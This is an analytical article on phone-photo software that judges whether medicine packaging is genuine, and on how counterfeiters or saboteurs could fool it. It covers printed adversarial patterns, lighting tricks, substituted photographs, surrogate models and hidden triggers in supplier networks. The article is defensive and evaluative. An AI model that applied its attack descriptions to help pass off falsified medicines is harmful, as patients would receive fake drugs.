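# Adversarial manipulation of image-based counterfeit medicine detection: attacks and defences

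## How software judges a medicine from a photograph of its packaging

Packaging checkers are programs that estimate from an ordinary photograph whether a medicine's box, label or blister strip came from the manufacturer named on it. A customs officer, pharmacist or patient takes the picture with a phone, and the program, usually running on a server, returns a verdict within seconds, without a laboratory or chemical test. Most such programs use a convolutional neural network (CNN), an image model that applies layers of learned local filters and then outputs a score for each class, here "genuine" and "counterfeit".

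These systems are meant to detect falsified medicines. The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2024) defines falsified products as those that "deliberately misrepresent their identity, composition or source". It uses "substandard" for products that fall short of quality standards, often because of poor manufacturing. Together, the two groups make up at least one in ten medicines in poorer countries (those that WHO classes as low- or middle-income). This figure comes from a 2017 WHO estimate, which counted medicines that failed quality tests. WHO does not break the figure down between the two groups, so it does not show how many medicines are falsified.

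A photograph helps with only part of this problem, because the software assesses the packaging and the user infers the contents from the result. Weak tablets from a careless but legitimate factory come in genuine boxes. The everyday term "counterfeit pack" covers packaging that someone has made or reused to pass off a falsified medicine as genuine. Reused packaging is also hard to detect from a photograph, since a real carton is still real after someone refills it with chalk.

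WHO lists mobile apps, along with handheld spectrometers and track-and-trace systems, among the technologies that improve detection when backed by solid regulation. Falsifiers copy cheap painkillers as well as very expensive cancer drugs, according to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*. A checker for general use would therefore have to handle many package designs, each in several sizes, strengths and languages.

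### One photograph, step by step

The best-documented pipeline authenticates the crocodile emblem on Lacoste polo shirts. The Paris company Cypheme built it, and Garcia-Cotte, Mellouli and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Deep neural network-based detection of counterfeit products from smartphone images*. The paper mentions medicines only as a proposed use, but the stages would be much the same for a carton of tablets.

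When someone photographs a carton, the phone records the image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. Those numbers depend on the printed carton, but also on the lighting, the camera angle, the lens, and the phone's sharpening and compression. Garcia-Cotte and colleagues wanted their system to work in shops and warehouses, at customs checkpoints and outdoors, so they trained it on pictures from many phones in uncontrolled light.

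Next, a detector draws a box around the part of the picture that the software will examine. Cypheme's engineers retrained EfficientDet D0, a small general-purpose object detector, to find the emblem on the neck tag. On a medicine, the region might be a logo, the panel with the drug's name or the whole front of the carton. Later steps use only the pixels inside the box, so if the detector puts the box in the wrong place, they analyse the wrong part of the picture.

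The software then aligns the cropped region by rotating, shifting and rescaling it so that each printed feature lands in roughly the same position every time. These are affine transformations, which keep parallel lines parallel. They correct fairly well for a tilted phone but can do little about a label that curves around a bottle. Cypheme adds a spatial transformer network, a module inside the CNN that learns during training to correct the remaining misalignment.

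The CNN then converts the aligned picture into a score between 0 and 1. Cypheme's system classifies a pack as genuine if its score is above a threshold of 0.5, and as counterfeit otherwise. The user can change this threshold. A regulator searching for a lethal batch might raise it to 0.9, tolerating many more false rejects (genuine packs flagged as counterfeit) to get fewer false accepts (counterfeit packs passed as genuine). Garcia-Cotte and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from a cost matrix, a table that assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake.

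The system can also reject an image as ambiguous if the picture is blurred or the evidence in it is mixed. This is commonly done with two thresholds. A pack passes if its score is above the upper threshold and is flagged if its score is below the lower one. If the score falls in between, the user is told to take another picture or ask a person. When a vendor quotes a "rejection rate", it is easy to confuse rejected images with rejected packs.

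### What the network computes

A filter in a CNN is a small grid of numbers, often 3 by 3, that slides across the picture. At each position, the computer multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over blank cardboard, where every pixel has the value 120, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over the edge of a printed letter, with dark ink at 50 on the left and white board at 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 50) = 450. So this filter responds to vertical edges. Later layers apply more filters to the results of earlier ones, so they can respond to corners, then letter shapes, then larger arrangements. The numbers in the filters are weights, which nobody chooses by hand. Cypheme's best network had 133 million weights in 380 layers.

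The last layer adds up its inputs to get one number, $z$, and usually converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Packs with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily genuine nine times out of ten, although people often read the score as a probability.

Training needs a measure of how wrong a score is, and that measure is the loss. Garcia-Cotte and colleagues used binary cross-entropy,

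$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right],$$

where $y$ is 1 for a genuine item and 0 for a counterfeit. For a genuine item with a score of 0.9 the loss is about 0.11. If the score is 0.1 the loss is about 2.30, some twenty times as much, so confident mistakes weigh heavily.

The gradient is a list with one number for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of pictures. Cypheme's engineers started with a network that already classified ordinary images, rather than with random weights, and continued training it on emblems (transfer learning), which is why some twenty thousand pictures were enough. They stopped once performance on a separate validation set no longer improved, since further training would mostly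 have fitted the quirks of the training pictures.

The same calculus can be applied to the pixels while the weights stay fixed. The gradient then has one entry per pixel value, showing how the loss would change if that spot became slightly brighter. Ordinary training doesn't use this gradient, but an attacker with access to the model would want it.

### Four designs and their evidence

Cypheme's system classifies products directly as genuine or fake, and its published results are the strongest of any discussed here. Garcia-Cotte and colleagues used 20,945 images for training, 8,747 for validation and 1,702 for testing. Lacoste supplied genuine shirts, fakes and "super fakes" (copies that fool some experts), and customs officers contributed photographs from around the world. Staff at a Lacoste returns centre in Troyes also tested the system on shirts returned by online customers. The best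 network reached 99.71% accuracy after rejecting 3.06% of the images as ambiguous.

Of 1,702 test images, the system left about 52 unclassified and got about five of the others wrong. Another sample of the same size could easily have produced two errors or ten. ConvNeXt-base, one of the eight rival networks, rejected nothing and scored 98.95%, which is about 18 errors. The winning system therefore made roughly 13 fewer errors and left about 52 images to be checked again. That may well be worthwhile at a returns desk, but less so in a crowded dispensary.

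The paper gives one overall accuracy figure but no separate rates for false accepts and false rejects, which matter most for medicines. The test cannot support the paper's suggestion that the system may outperform human experts, because Lacoste's own experts labelled the fakes, and a super fake that fooled them would have counted as genuine. The paper also lists robustness to adversarial counter-measures among the design goals met, but includes no attack test to support this. Its claims about the trade-off between accuracy and rejection are more careful, and it describes its specific result as "highly unlikely to generalize".

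This result may not carry over to medicines. A counterfeit Lacoste crocodile differs from the real one in stitching and thread, whereas a counterfeit carton differs in ink, board, fonts and folds, which may be harder to make out in a photograph taken at arm's length. The classifier also needs labelled counterfeits of the specific product. Lacoste had a steady supply, but a manufacturer that has just discovered the first counterfeits of its drug may have only a few boxes.

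A second design needs no examples of fakes because it checks a few rules instead. Edegbe and Tone (2025), in *Development of an AI-based Application for Counterfeit Medicine Detection*, built a web application for the Nigerian market that looks for the logo of an approved company and, if it finds one, reads the text on the back of the strip and checks the spelling. The logo detector is a retrained version of YOLO-NAS, an off-the-shelf object detector. Google's text-reading service extracts the words, a language model removes names of people, places and brands, and the open-source spell-checker Hunspell checks the rest. If any word fails the spell-check, the application rejects the medicine.

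The developers trained the detector on only 322 logo images for 14 brands, gathered from company websites and social media, which they expanded to 2,960 by rotating, shifting, zooming and mirroring them. Mirroring is an odd choice because genuine packs don't carry reversed logos. The detector reached a precision of 85.3%, the share of its detections that were correct, and a recall of 75.3%, the share of the logos present that it found. Its mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence settings and brands, was 79.3%. These figures measure how well the software finds logos. Edegbe and Tone aimed for at least 85% accuracy in telling genuine medicines from counterfeits, but they report no accuracy figure for that task.

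The reported results suggest that false rejects are a problem. Sixteen students evaluated the application, and in every session the text reader got between 11.3% and 14.8% of words wrong, above the paper's 10% benchmark for good performance. On a panel of 50 words, that is about six or seven misread words. The filter will remove some of these as names, and some will happen to form another English word, but a spell-checker can't distinguish the rest from a counterfeiter's typos. The logo detector's recall of 75.3% adds to the false rejects, because a genuine pack also fails if the detector misses its logo. The rules, as designed, also pass a counterfeit pack that has a clean copy of the logo and correct spelling.

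A third approach compares each scan with a stored reference. The developer enrols each product from photographs of genuine packs or from the manufacturer's artwork files (the digital originals that go to the printer), and the software measures how far a new scan departs from the reference. In principle this needs no counterfeits for training, and it can detect a wrong font or a shifted line that a logo detector would ignore. However, whenever the manufacturer redesigns a carton, someone has to enrol the new version, or genuine packs will begin to fail the check.

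TrueMed, which sells a phone-based checker for medicine packs, describes a system like this. Its app sends every scan to the company's server, and products or packages have to be "trained in" before the app can validate them. According to an entry on the website of the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, the method requires no change to the medicine or its package, so it works for products already in circulation. The entry also mentions comparison and forensic tools. In a press release about a large pharmaceutical customer, TrueMed claims that the software identifies counterfeit drugs "in seconds". All of this is the vendor's promotional account, which gives an idea of the system's design and speed but no evidence about its errors.

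The newest option replaces the dedicated checker with a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that accepts pictures along with text and answers in prose. Grover Lab's *Identifying fake cosmetics using artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an informal trial by a group at the University of California, Riverside, that normally develops cheap tests for fake medicines. The lab took six photographs of each of three packages of a lip tint that counterfeiters are known to copy, uploaded them to Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and asked whether the tube was authentic. It then asked for any other red flags, which may have suggested to the model that there were some.

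Package A was a fake that the lab had bought on eBay for about $5, a quarter of the normal price. Gemini called it counterfeit and gave some impressive reasons. The ingredients list on the box had an exclamation mark in place of the last letter of "Diisostearyl", probably because the counterfeiter had used automatic text recognition. The box and the tube named different companies as the responsible distributor, a mismatch between photographs that the lab's examiner had missed. Gemini also said the batch number circulates on fakes, and the lab had found it on several counterfeits from different sellers.

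But Gemini also reported that the tube misspelled "SOLUTIONS", when in fact glare from the room lighting lay across a letter in a correctly spelled word. The lab attributes several of the model's mistakes to photographic artefacts like this. The Nigerian application has the same weakness, because it treats a misreading of the photograph as an error on the package. One correctly identified fake is also very weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that called every package fake would have got package A right too.

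For medicines, the trial assumes that a general model knows, or can find, what a drug's genuine pack looks like and which batch numbers are suspect. That is plausible for a heavily discussed cosmetic, but much less so for a generic antimalarial with a regional distributor. Testing the two kinds of tool also differs in practice, because the classifier returns a score that an operator can set a threshold on, while the chat model returns a paragraph.

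### Recognising a drug is a different task

Much of the software described as computer vision for medicines identifies the product in a picture or finds and counts tablets, but does not judge authenticity. A product recogniser should therefore give an excellent counterfeit of a brand-name painkiller the same label as the genuine product.

Recognising a product and checking its authenticity have conflicting training requirements. Engineers train a recogniser to ignore small variations, so that it gives the same answer for a faded carton, a slightly different red or a reprinted leaflet, but an authenticity checker depends on some of those variations. Garcia-Cotte and colleagues describe the problem as separating the "noise" of lighting and ordinary manufacturing variation from the "signal" of counterfeit manufacture. A network that has learned to treat both as noise will identify products accurately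 but accept fakes as genuine.

*A framework for enhancing pharmaceutical integrity and patient safety* (Harshvardhan, Parikh and colleagues, 2026, *Scientific Reports*) describes a system that combines a phone app, a database and an image model. In practice, a printed QR code authenticates the medicine, although the abstract uses the term "dual-authentication". The manufacturer registers each strip of tablets and prints a code with a unique identifier on it. At the point of sale, the pharmacist scans the code, and a server checks whether the identifier belongs to a legitimate batch and whether the strip has already been sold, has expired or is under recall. A strip with an unknown code fails this check.

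The image model counts tablets so that the database can keep track of a strip after it is cut. Indian pharmacists often cut a strip to sell a few tablets, and the expiry date may stay on the other piece. The model's only class is "pill", so it cannot label a medicine genuine or counterfeit. Harshvardhan and colleagues used 135 images: 92 for training, 23 for validation, and 20 that they added and labelled themselves for testing. Precision was 0.80 and recall 0.73. At that recall, the model would miss an average of two or three tablets on a strip of ten. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that it rarely confuses pills with the background, although they acknowledge that the dataset is small. They ran 15 basic software tests on the app and tried it on a printed imitation of a coded strip, but have yet to deploy it in pharmacies.

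None of these numbers measures how well the framework tells real medicines from fake ones. The framework does address a real need. Of the 450 people who answered the paper's questionnaire, most of them in India, 7.3% said they carefully check packaging quality, and 2.4% used technology such as QR codes.

### What a 99% accurate checker does with 10,000 packs

Accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common counterfeits are. Suppose an inspector uses a tool to check 10,000 packs, of which 1% are counterfeit, and the tool correctly classifies 99% of counterfeit packs and 99% of genuine ones. It will flag 99 of the 100 counterfeits, but also 99 of the 9,900 genuine packs, so only half of the packs it flags are counterfeit.

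Now suppose someone alters the counterfeits so that the tool detects 40% of them, while its behaviour on genuine packs stays the same.

| | Tool as measured | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit packs flagged | 99 | 40 |
| Counterfeit packs passed (false accepts) | 1 | 60 |
| Genuine packs flagged (false rejects) | 99 | 99 |
| Genuine packs passed | 9,801 | 9,801 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.00% | 98.41% |

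After the attack, sixty times as many counterfeits reach patients, but overall accuracy falls by about half a percentage point. The share of passed packs that are counterfeit rises from roughly 1 in 9,800 to about 1 in 164. An operator who watches only overall accuracy would probably attribute the drop to chance. The number of alarms falls from 198 to 139, but that would also happen if fewer counterfeits had arrived that month.

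The 40% is assumed for this calculation, because there appear to be no published studies of direct attacks on a medicine-packaging checker. Moving the threshold would recover some of the lost detections but also reject more genuine packs. With the numbers in the table, each additional percentage point of false rejects means 99 more genuine packs for someone to examine.

The share of counterfeits matters just as much. WHO's figure of one in ten is a poor estimate of that share because it includes substandard medicines in genuine packaging and applies only to low- and middle-income countries. These qualifications are often lost when the figure is quoted. Harshvardhan and colleagues, for instance, cite WHO for the claim that falsified medicines make up 10% of the global pharmaceutical trade. In a market where one pack in ten were counterfeit, the same checker would raise 990 true alarms and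 only 90 false ones per 10,000 packs. Its users would have good reason to trust it, and the same attack would let 600 counterfeits through.

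## What separates an adversarial manipulation from a good fake

A drop in detection like the one in the last table could have several causes. The counterfeiter might have printed a pattern that exploits the network's filters, bought a better press, or found a supply of empty genuine bottles. Retraining the network might defeat the pattern, but it wouldn't help detect fakes packaged in genuine bottles. Researchers call something like the printed pattern an "adversarial example", though they disagree about what else the term covers.

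### The formal definition

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its true label and $f(x)$ the model's answer. An attacker adds a change $\delta$, a grid of numbers the same size as the image, chosen from an allowed set $\Delta$. The result is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y, \qquad \delta\in\Delta .$$

The allowed set usually contains every change up to some maximum size ε, the perturbation budget. *SDM* (2026), a paper on measuring robustness, gives the standard form, $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change and $p$ sets how its size is measured. With $p=\infty$, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under a budget of 4 grey levels, a pixel value of 120 can then become anything from 116 to 124, and every pixel can change at once.

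Some definitions are looser. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. They don't require a starting image or a limit on how much it is changed. The US standards agency NIST (2025) does require a starting image, which the attacker modifies so that the model's prediction changes but the result still resembles the original.

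The word "wrong" also needs care. Write $x'$ for the altered image and $c$ for the true labelling. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found researchers using three different tests:

- prediction change, $f(x')\neq f(x)$: the model's answer differs from its earlier answer;
- corrupted instance, $f(x')\neq c(x)$: the answer differs from the true label of the original;
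- error region, $f(x')\neq c(x')$: the answer differs from the true label of the altered image.

All three agree if the model was originally right and the change doesn't affect the true label, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity". Otherwise they can give very different results. In one of the paper's toy problems, the inputs are strings of random bits, and a rule answers "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 2 bits and the learned rule on 20. By the paper's theorems, an attacker must flip about 10 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, but at most 3 to make that answer wrong. Fewer flips are enough to make it wrong because the attacker can change the true answer while the learned rule's answer stays the same.

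### A true label outside the picture

In most image tasks, a person can supply the true label by looking. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating attacks with human observers, includes in its definition the requirement that people still assign the altered picture to its original class. That doesn't work for medicines, because people who look at a photograph of a good counterfeit will wrongly call it genuine.

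WHO's definition of a falsified product doesn't mention appearance either. The World Health Assembly's fuller 2017 text, quoted by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), covers "any substitution, adulteration, reproduction of an authorized medical product". Substitution and adulteration can happen inside a genuine container.

The label therefore belongs to the physical pack. If $o$ is the pack and $s$ is the light, angle and phone, the image is $x=g(o,s)$, but the label $y(o)$ depends on who made the pack and what is in it. A counterfeiter can print a pattern on the carton, shine a red lamp on it or edit every pixel of the photograph without changing what is in the tablets. Truth proximity therefore holds for such changes of any size, whereas a large enough change to an ordinary picture turns a cat into a dog. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions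 via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) both exclude changes that alter the true label. With medicines, that exclusion matters only when someone changes the product itself.

This makes testing easier in one respect. According to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), researchers usually can't measure the error-region version because they have no labels for altered inputs. But a tester who alters a counterfeit carton already knows where it came from, and so has its label.

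It also removes the usual reason for a small perturbation budget, which is to keep the true label fixed. The remaining limits are practical, since the pack has to get past the people who handle it. Gilmer and colleagues call this a "non-suspicious input", meaning that the attacker can produce anything that looks real to a human. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need an altered input indistinguishable from the original and found no compelling example. Counterfeiters print the whole carton, so they can change much more than a few grey levels per pixel.

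### Six cases

| Case | Truth | Tool's answer | Kind of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit carton with a faint pattern that flips the score | Counterfeit | Genuine | Adversarial example | A more robust model, or removal of the pattern |
| Near-perfect reprint | Counterfeit | Genuine | Skilled counterfeiting | Evidence that the photograph lacks |
| Genuine vial refilled with something else | Falsified contents | Genuine | Reuse of packaging | Destroying empties, tracking each pack, testing contents |
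| Genuine box in coloured light, so that it fails | Genuine | Counterfeit | Adversarial example if deliberate, otherwise ordinary error | A new picture in white light |
| Seller of fakes uploads a photograph of genuine stock | Goods on sale are counterfeit | Genuine | Substituted photograph | Control over who takes the picture, and of what |
| Manufacturer's redesign that the model has not seen | Genuine | Counterfeit | Ordinary error | Enrolling the design before it ships |

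The patterned carton meets every version of the definition because the tool would have flagged the counterfeit without the pattern, the pattern changes the tool's result, and the contents stay the same.

The reprint is harder to classify. Under the formula alone, it counts as an adversarial example with $\delta=0$, because a model that is already wrong about an image needs no change to it, as *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* points out. *SCOOTER* excludes a reprint that the tool never caught, because it requires the model to classify the unaltered image correctly. Under the broad definition of Gilmer and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the counterfeiter meant to fool software or pharmacists, even if the cartons are identical.

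The choice of remedy depends more on whether a better model could have given the right answer from the same photograph. With the patterned carton it probably could, since the flaws that revealed the plain counterfeit are still there unless the pattern covers them. If the reprint's flaws are too fine for the camera to record, no model can find them.

The closest parallel to the reprint in the research literature comes from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), in which small changes altered an image's true class but not the model's classification. Human labellers could see the new class in those images, whereas nobody can see that a perfect reprint is fake. The paper also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models less accurate on these other images. This is worrying for packaging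 checkers because one trained to ignore faint patterns might also learn to ignore the faint printing differences that distinguish a fake. That assumes the network responds to both in similar ways, which is plausible but apparently untested on medicine packs.

When the seller attaches a photograph of genuine stock to other goods, the tool correctly classifies the picture as genuine, so retraining it would not help. This fraud has more in common with attacks on the platform around a model, which NIST leaves to traditional cybersecurity.

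Whether the box in coloured light counts as manipulation can depend on intent. A customs officer's sodium lamp and a saboteur's lamp could produce the same image, and in either case the sensible first response is to take another photograph. If pictures from one warehouse keep failing, though, someone should find out who controls the lighting there. After a packaging redesign, by contrast, every pack in the new style fails, wherever people photograph it.

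A counterfeiter should prefer a reprint that passes both the pharmacist's inspection and the software's check to one that needs an adversarial pattern. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar argument about a much-studied attack on self-driving cars, in which someone subtly alters a stop sign. They doubt an attacker would bother, because knocking the sign over is easier and always works. They also expect an intruder to prefer a disguise that fools the guard as well as the face-recognition system. A pattern becomes attractive when the software detects a flaw that the printer can't fix. Once the pattern works, it adds almost nothing to the cost of each carton, whereas refilling needs a genuine empty package for every fake.

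### Errors without an attacker

Lighting and camera settings can cause large errors by accident. Cha, Woo and colleagues (2021) trained a CNN to recognise 19 kinds of pill from smartphone pictures in *Effects of Background Colors, Flashes, and Exposure Values on the Accuracy*. They took the reference pictures in a photo box with two LED panels, a black background and no flash. On new pictures from the same box, the network's first answer was right 84.54% of the time, and its top five included the right pill 99.89% of the time.

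They then photographed the pills on black and white backgrounds, with and without flash, at three exposure settings. In the best of these twelve combinations, the network's first answer was right only 51.1% of the time. With a black background, flash and the brightest exposure, the right pill was among the network's top five answers for 26.8% of pictures, little better than the 26.3% expected from picking five of the 19 pills at random. With the same background and flash but the darkest exposure, the top-five figure rose to 72.6%.

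The background mattered even though the software cut out the pill and discarded everything around it. This is probably because phones adjust brightness and colour to the whole scene, so a black table changes the recorded colour of the pill. That is serious for drugs such as Amaryl, a diabetes drug whose 1 mg, 2 mg and 4 mg tablets differ only in colour.

These percentages are for pill recognition, and applying them to packs assumes that lighting affects a carton's appearance as much. A carton's text and logos stay readable in odd light, so recognition would probably suffer less. Authenticity checks might suffer more if the tool relies on the exact shade of an ink. The network was also trained on photo-box pictures, whereas Cypheme's emblem checker was trained on pictures taken in varied lighting. Anyone who claims to have fooled a checker with a coloured lamp should therefore also report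 how often it fails under ordinary bad lighting.

### Can a picture settle authenticity?

There is a simple argument that it can't:

1. Authenticity is a fact about where a medicine came from.
2. An image model has only the image.
3. Some genuine and some counterfeit packs give the same image.
4. So no image model judges both correctly.

Suppose that a genuine pack and a counterfeit give the same image, and that the tool labels that image genuine with probability $q$. It wrongly passes the counterfeit with probability $q$ and wrongly flags the genuine pack with probability $1-q$. These error rates add up to 1 for any $q$, so a new threshold or more training can lower one only by raising the other.

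How much this matters depends on how many counterfeits look identical to genuine packs in photographs. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 packs are counterfeit, and the tool is right about 99% of each kind. If 30 of the 100 are refilled genuine packs that photograph exactly like untouched ones, the tool will pass 99% of them, as it does genuine packs. Even if it flags 99% of the other 70, it will catch only about 70 of the 100 counterfeits, without any attack on the network. The figure of 30 is an assumption, and in a market without refilled packs the tool would not miss these extra counterfeits.

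The third premise is the most open to dispute. Manufacturers can print very fine detail, and every piece of carton board has a random surface texture, its paper fingerprint. If nobody can copy these features, a counterfeit should never look exactly like a genuine pack. Experiments would have to show how well machines can copy them, but the premise is about images, and two different cartons can give the same image if the camera doesn't resolve the difference. A carton 150 mm wide that fills a photograph 4,000 pixels across gets about 27 pixels per millimetre. Many CNNs first shrink the picture to 224 pixels across, so each pixel covers two-thirds of a millimetre. Fine print then blurs, and paper fibres disappear. A close-up of a small protected area would keep much more detail, so the premise is more likely to hold for a snapshot of the whole box than for a purpose-built scan. Checking a texture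 also requires a stored record of each genuine pack, which the image alone doesn't provide.

Visible flaws expose some fakes. *Visual assessment of antimicrobial medicine packaging and labeling quality in pharmacies* (Orman, Ankah and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier examination of the packaging of 20 seized medicines, which found all but one to be fake, but those packs were already under suspicion. In the paper's own survey of 275 antimicrobial packs from pharmacies in Ho, Ghana, 182 had no registration number on display, so a checker that treated a missing number as proof of fraud would have rejected two-thirds of the stock. Only 6 had spelling or punctuation errors. The survey was purely visual, so nobody knows how many of the 275 were falsified. Orman and colleagues treat poor packaging as a reason to investigate further.

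Reused packaging is the best evidence for the third premise, because the print and paper texture are the manufacturer's own. In 2024, police in New Delhi arrested a group of men for allegedly refilling empty vials of Keytruda, Merck's expensive cancer drug, with antifungal medicine. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that police records listed 519 empty vials from one defendant's flat. His lawyer says the police fabricated that claim, and the defendants are awaiting trial. WHO has recorded 36 product reports of falsified Keytruda since 2019, but that count doesn't show how many involved refilled vials.

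The American evidence is firmer. The drug maker Gilead sued a network of sellers over 85,247 allegedly counterfeit bottles of HIV medicine. According to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients* (2022), Gilead accused the network of collecting bottles from patients, removing identifying information, refilling and resealing them, and selling them with forged papers. A court later convicted the heads of one wholesaler in the case, Safe Chain Solutions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a patient testified that he lost consciousness for 24 hours after unknowingly taking the antipsychotic Seroquel from his HIV medicine bottle.

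Reuse can leave traces, which weakens the premise somewhat. The Department of Justice reports that many of the wholesaler's bottles were dirty or scuffed and that pharmacies complained repeatedly. A camera could have recorded the dirt, but genuine bottles also get scuffed in transit, and a photograph of a closed carton won't show that someone has tampered with the vial inside. In *India's counterfeit drug crisis and the role of AI*, pharmaceutical consultant Sumedha Nadkar therefore calls for stricter destruction of used containers, a remedy that doesn't involve cameras.

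A photograph is more useful when someone can check it against outside records, because the second premise then no longer holds. ICIJ reports that a cancer patient in Mérida, Mexico, photographed every box of Keytruda he received. When a television report listed falsified batch numbers, he found one in his photographs. This check fails if a counterfeit carries a valid number, and an Eli Lilly adviser says in Healthcare Packaging's *Is drug counterfeiting the perfect crime?* that counterfeiters now use valid numbers.

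India has given manufacturers of cancer drugs until July 2027 to put a code with a unique identifier on each pack, according to ICIJ's *After cancer drug counterfeiting scandal, India imposes new tracing requirements*. An expert quoted in the article warns that reused packaging could still pass if the buyer of the fake logs its code before anyone logs the genuine product.

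## Who could attack, and through which channel

A developer needs a threat model to decide which attacks to test. It describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources, which can differ greatly between attacks. For example, refilling a genuine vial takes no knowledge of image models, but printing a pattern that changes a network's score takes either a lot of knowledge or many attempts. The NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

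### Goals

Most counterfeiters want a false accept. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an integrity violation, meaning the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Causing the model to misidentify a product is also an integrity violation. For example, if a marketplace's software misidentifies a prescription sedative as a vitamin supplement, it may never send the listing's photograph to an authenticity check.

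A saboteur wants the tool to reject genuine packs. Enough false rejects could cause what NIST calls an availability breakdown, in which people can no longer get reliable service from the system. The inspector in the earlier example has 10,000 packs, 100 of them counterfeit, and a tool that correctly classifies 99% of each kind. If a saboteur makes 300 genuine packs fail, three of which would have failed anyway, the number of alarms rises from 198 to 495, and only one flagged pack in five is counterfeit instead of one in two. The tool still catches 99 of the 100 counterfeits, but staff who open four genuine packs for every counterfeit may stop using it.

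The third attacker goal NIST lists, privacy compromise, includes working out a model's weights or design from its outputs. A counterfeiter would mainly want this information to prepare one of the other attacks.

### Knowledge, channels and cost

In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit queries. Researchers use these terms loosely. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes one paper whose "white-box" attacker has no training data and another whose "black-box" attacker already holds models trained for the same task. A vendor's claim that its checker resists black-box attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the testers were allowed to see.

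An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute, craft an attack against it, and hope that the attack also fools the real model. Counterfeiters are well placed to do this for their own product because they can buy genuine packs and photograph as many of their own fakes as they like, whereas the manufacturer may have seized only a few.

The most relevant of the taxonomy's six attacker capabilities is control of the testing data, which here means the images given to the finished model. An attacker can alter these images through the printed pack, the scene around it or the uploaded file. An uploaded file can reach the software with every pixel as the attacker set it. A change to the printed pack must survive printing, the camera lens and the phone's image compression. Changes to the lighting affect large areas at once and give the attacker little fine control.

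To control the model or its source code, an attacker would normally have to be an insider or compromise a supplier. Developers do depend on suppliers. Cypheme started with networks that other people had trained, as did Edegbe and Tone. Vassilev and colleagues describe hidden triggers that researchers designed to survive even when a developer retrains a network's last few layers on clean data.

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include cost, because attackers don't launch attacks that are too expensive. They also warn against measuring cost by the number of queries alone. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit its solutions. For a counterfeiter, the costs would include test prints, staff time and the risk of wasting a whole print run on a pattern that doesn't work.

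### Four attackers

| Attacker | Usual goal | What they control | Likely knowledge | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit printer | False accept | The artwork on every carton | Verdicts from a public app, perhaps a substitute model | The change must survive printing and photography and look normal to handlers |
| Online seller | False accept or wrong product identity | The listing photographs | Whether the platform accepts a listing | The buyer can check the pack on delivery |
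| Dishonest distributor | False accept at inspection | Which packs inspectors see, the lighting, reports to the developer | How customers and inspectors use the tool | Invoices and other records lead back to the company |
| Brand saboteur | False reject | Genuine packs in storage or transit, false reports | None needed | Access to enough packs |

Whoever prints the counterfeit cartons has the most to gain from a pattern that fools the software, because the press repeats it on every carton. Someone who alters digital photographs may have to compute a new change for each one, although Vassilev and colleagues describe "universal" perturbations, single small changes that cause errors on most images and often work across different networks. A printed pattern would also have to work across many images, because people will photograph it at different angles with different phones.

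Repetition also makes the pattern easier to catch. In the earlier attack example, the tool still flagged 40% of the altered counterfeits. If every scan had an independent 40% chance of raising an alarm, ten scans from the same print run would all pass only 0.6% of the time. Scans of identical cartons aren't independent, so the true figure would be higher, but a run of thousands would probably set off some alarms. Once investigators recognise the pattern, they can look for it on other cartons. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a similar comment about cybercrime, that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious watermark.

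An online seller controls the image file and could make changes too fine to print. The seller usually doesn't need to, because an unaltered photograph of genuine stock will pass. Manipulation becomes more useful if a platform screens listings for restricted drugs or frequently copied brands, because the seller then wants the software not to recognise the product.

Counterfeit phone apps are a fairly close parallel, because their makers also choose the picture that the app store's software receives. Karunanayake, Rajasegaran and colleagues (2020), in *A Multi-modal Neural Embeddings Approach for Detecting Mobile Counterfeit Apps*, collected about 1.2 million apps from Google Play and found malware in 2,040 potential counterfeits of popular apps. They explain that a fake of a bird game might keep the original's colours and drawing style but show cats, which software that compares only the content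 of icons can miss. Their paper gives no evidence that the makers were trying to evade such software, and a customer looking for the original may not notice the cats.

A dishonest distributor can choose which packs the inspector photographs, for example by putting genuine cartons at the front of a mixed pallet. No image model can detect counterfeits that aren't photographed. The distributor also handles genuine and counterfeit stock side by side and may have a trusted account for reporting suspicious packs. If the developer trains the model on those reports, false ones could corrupt it.

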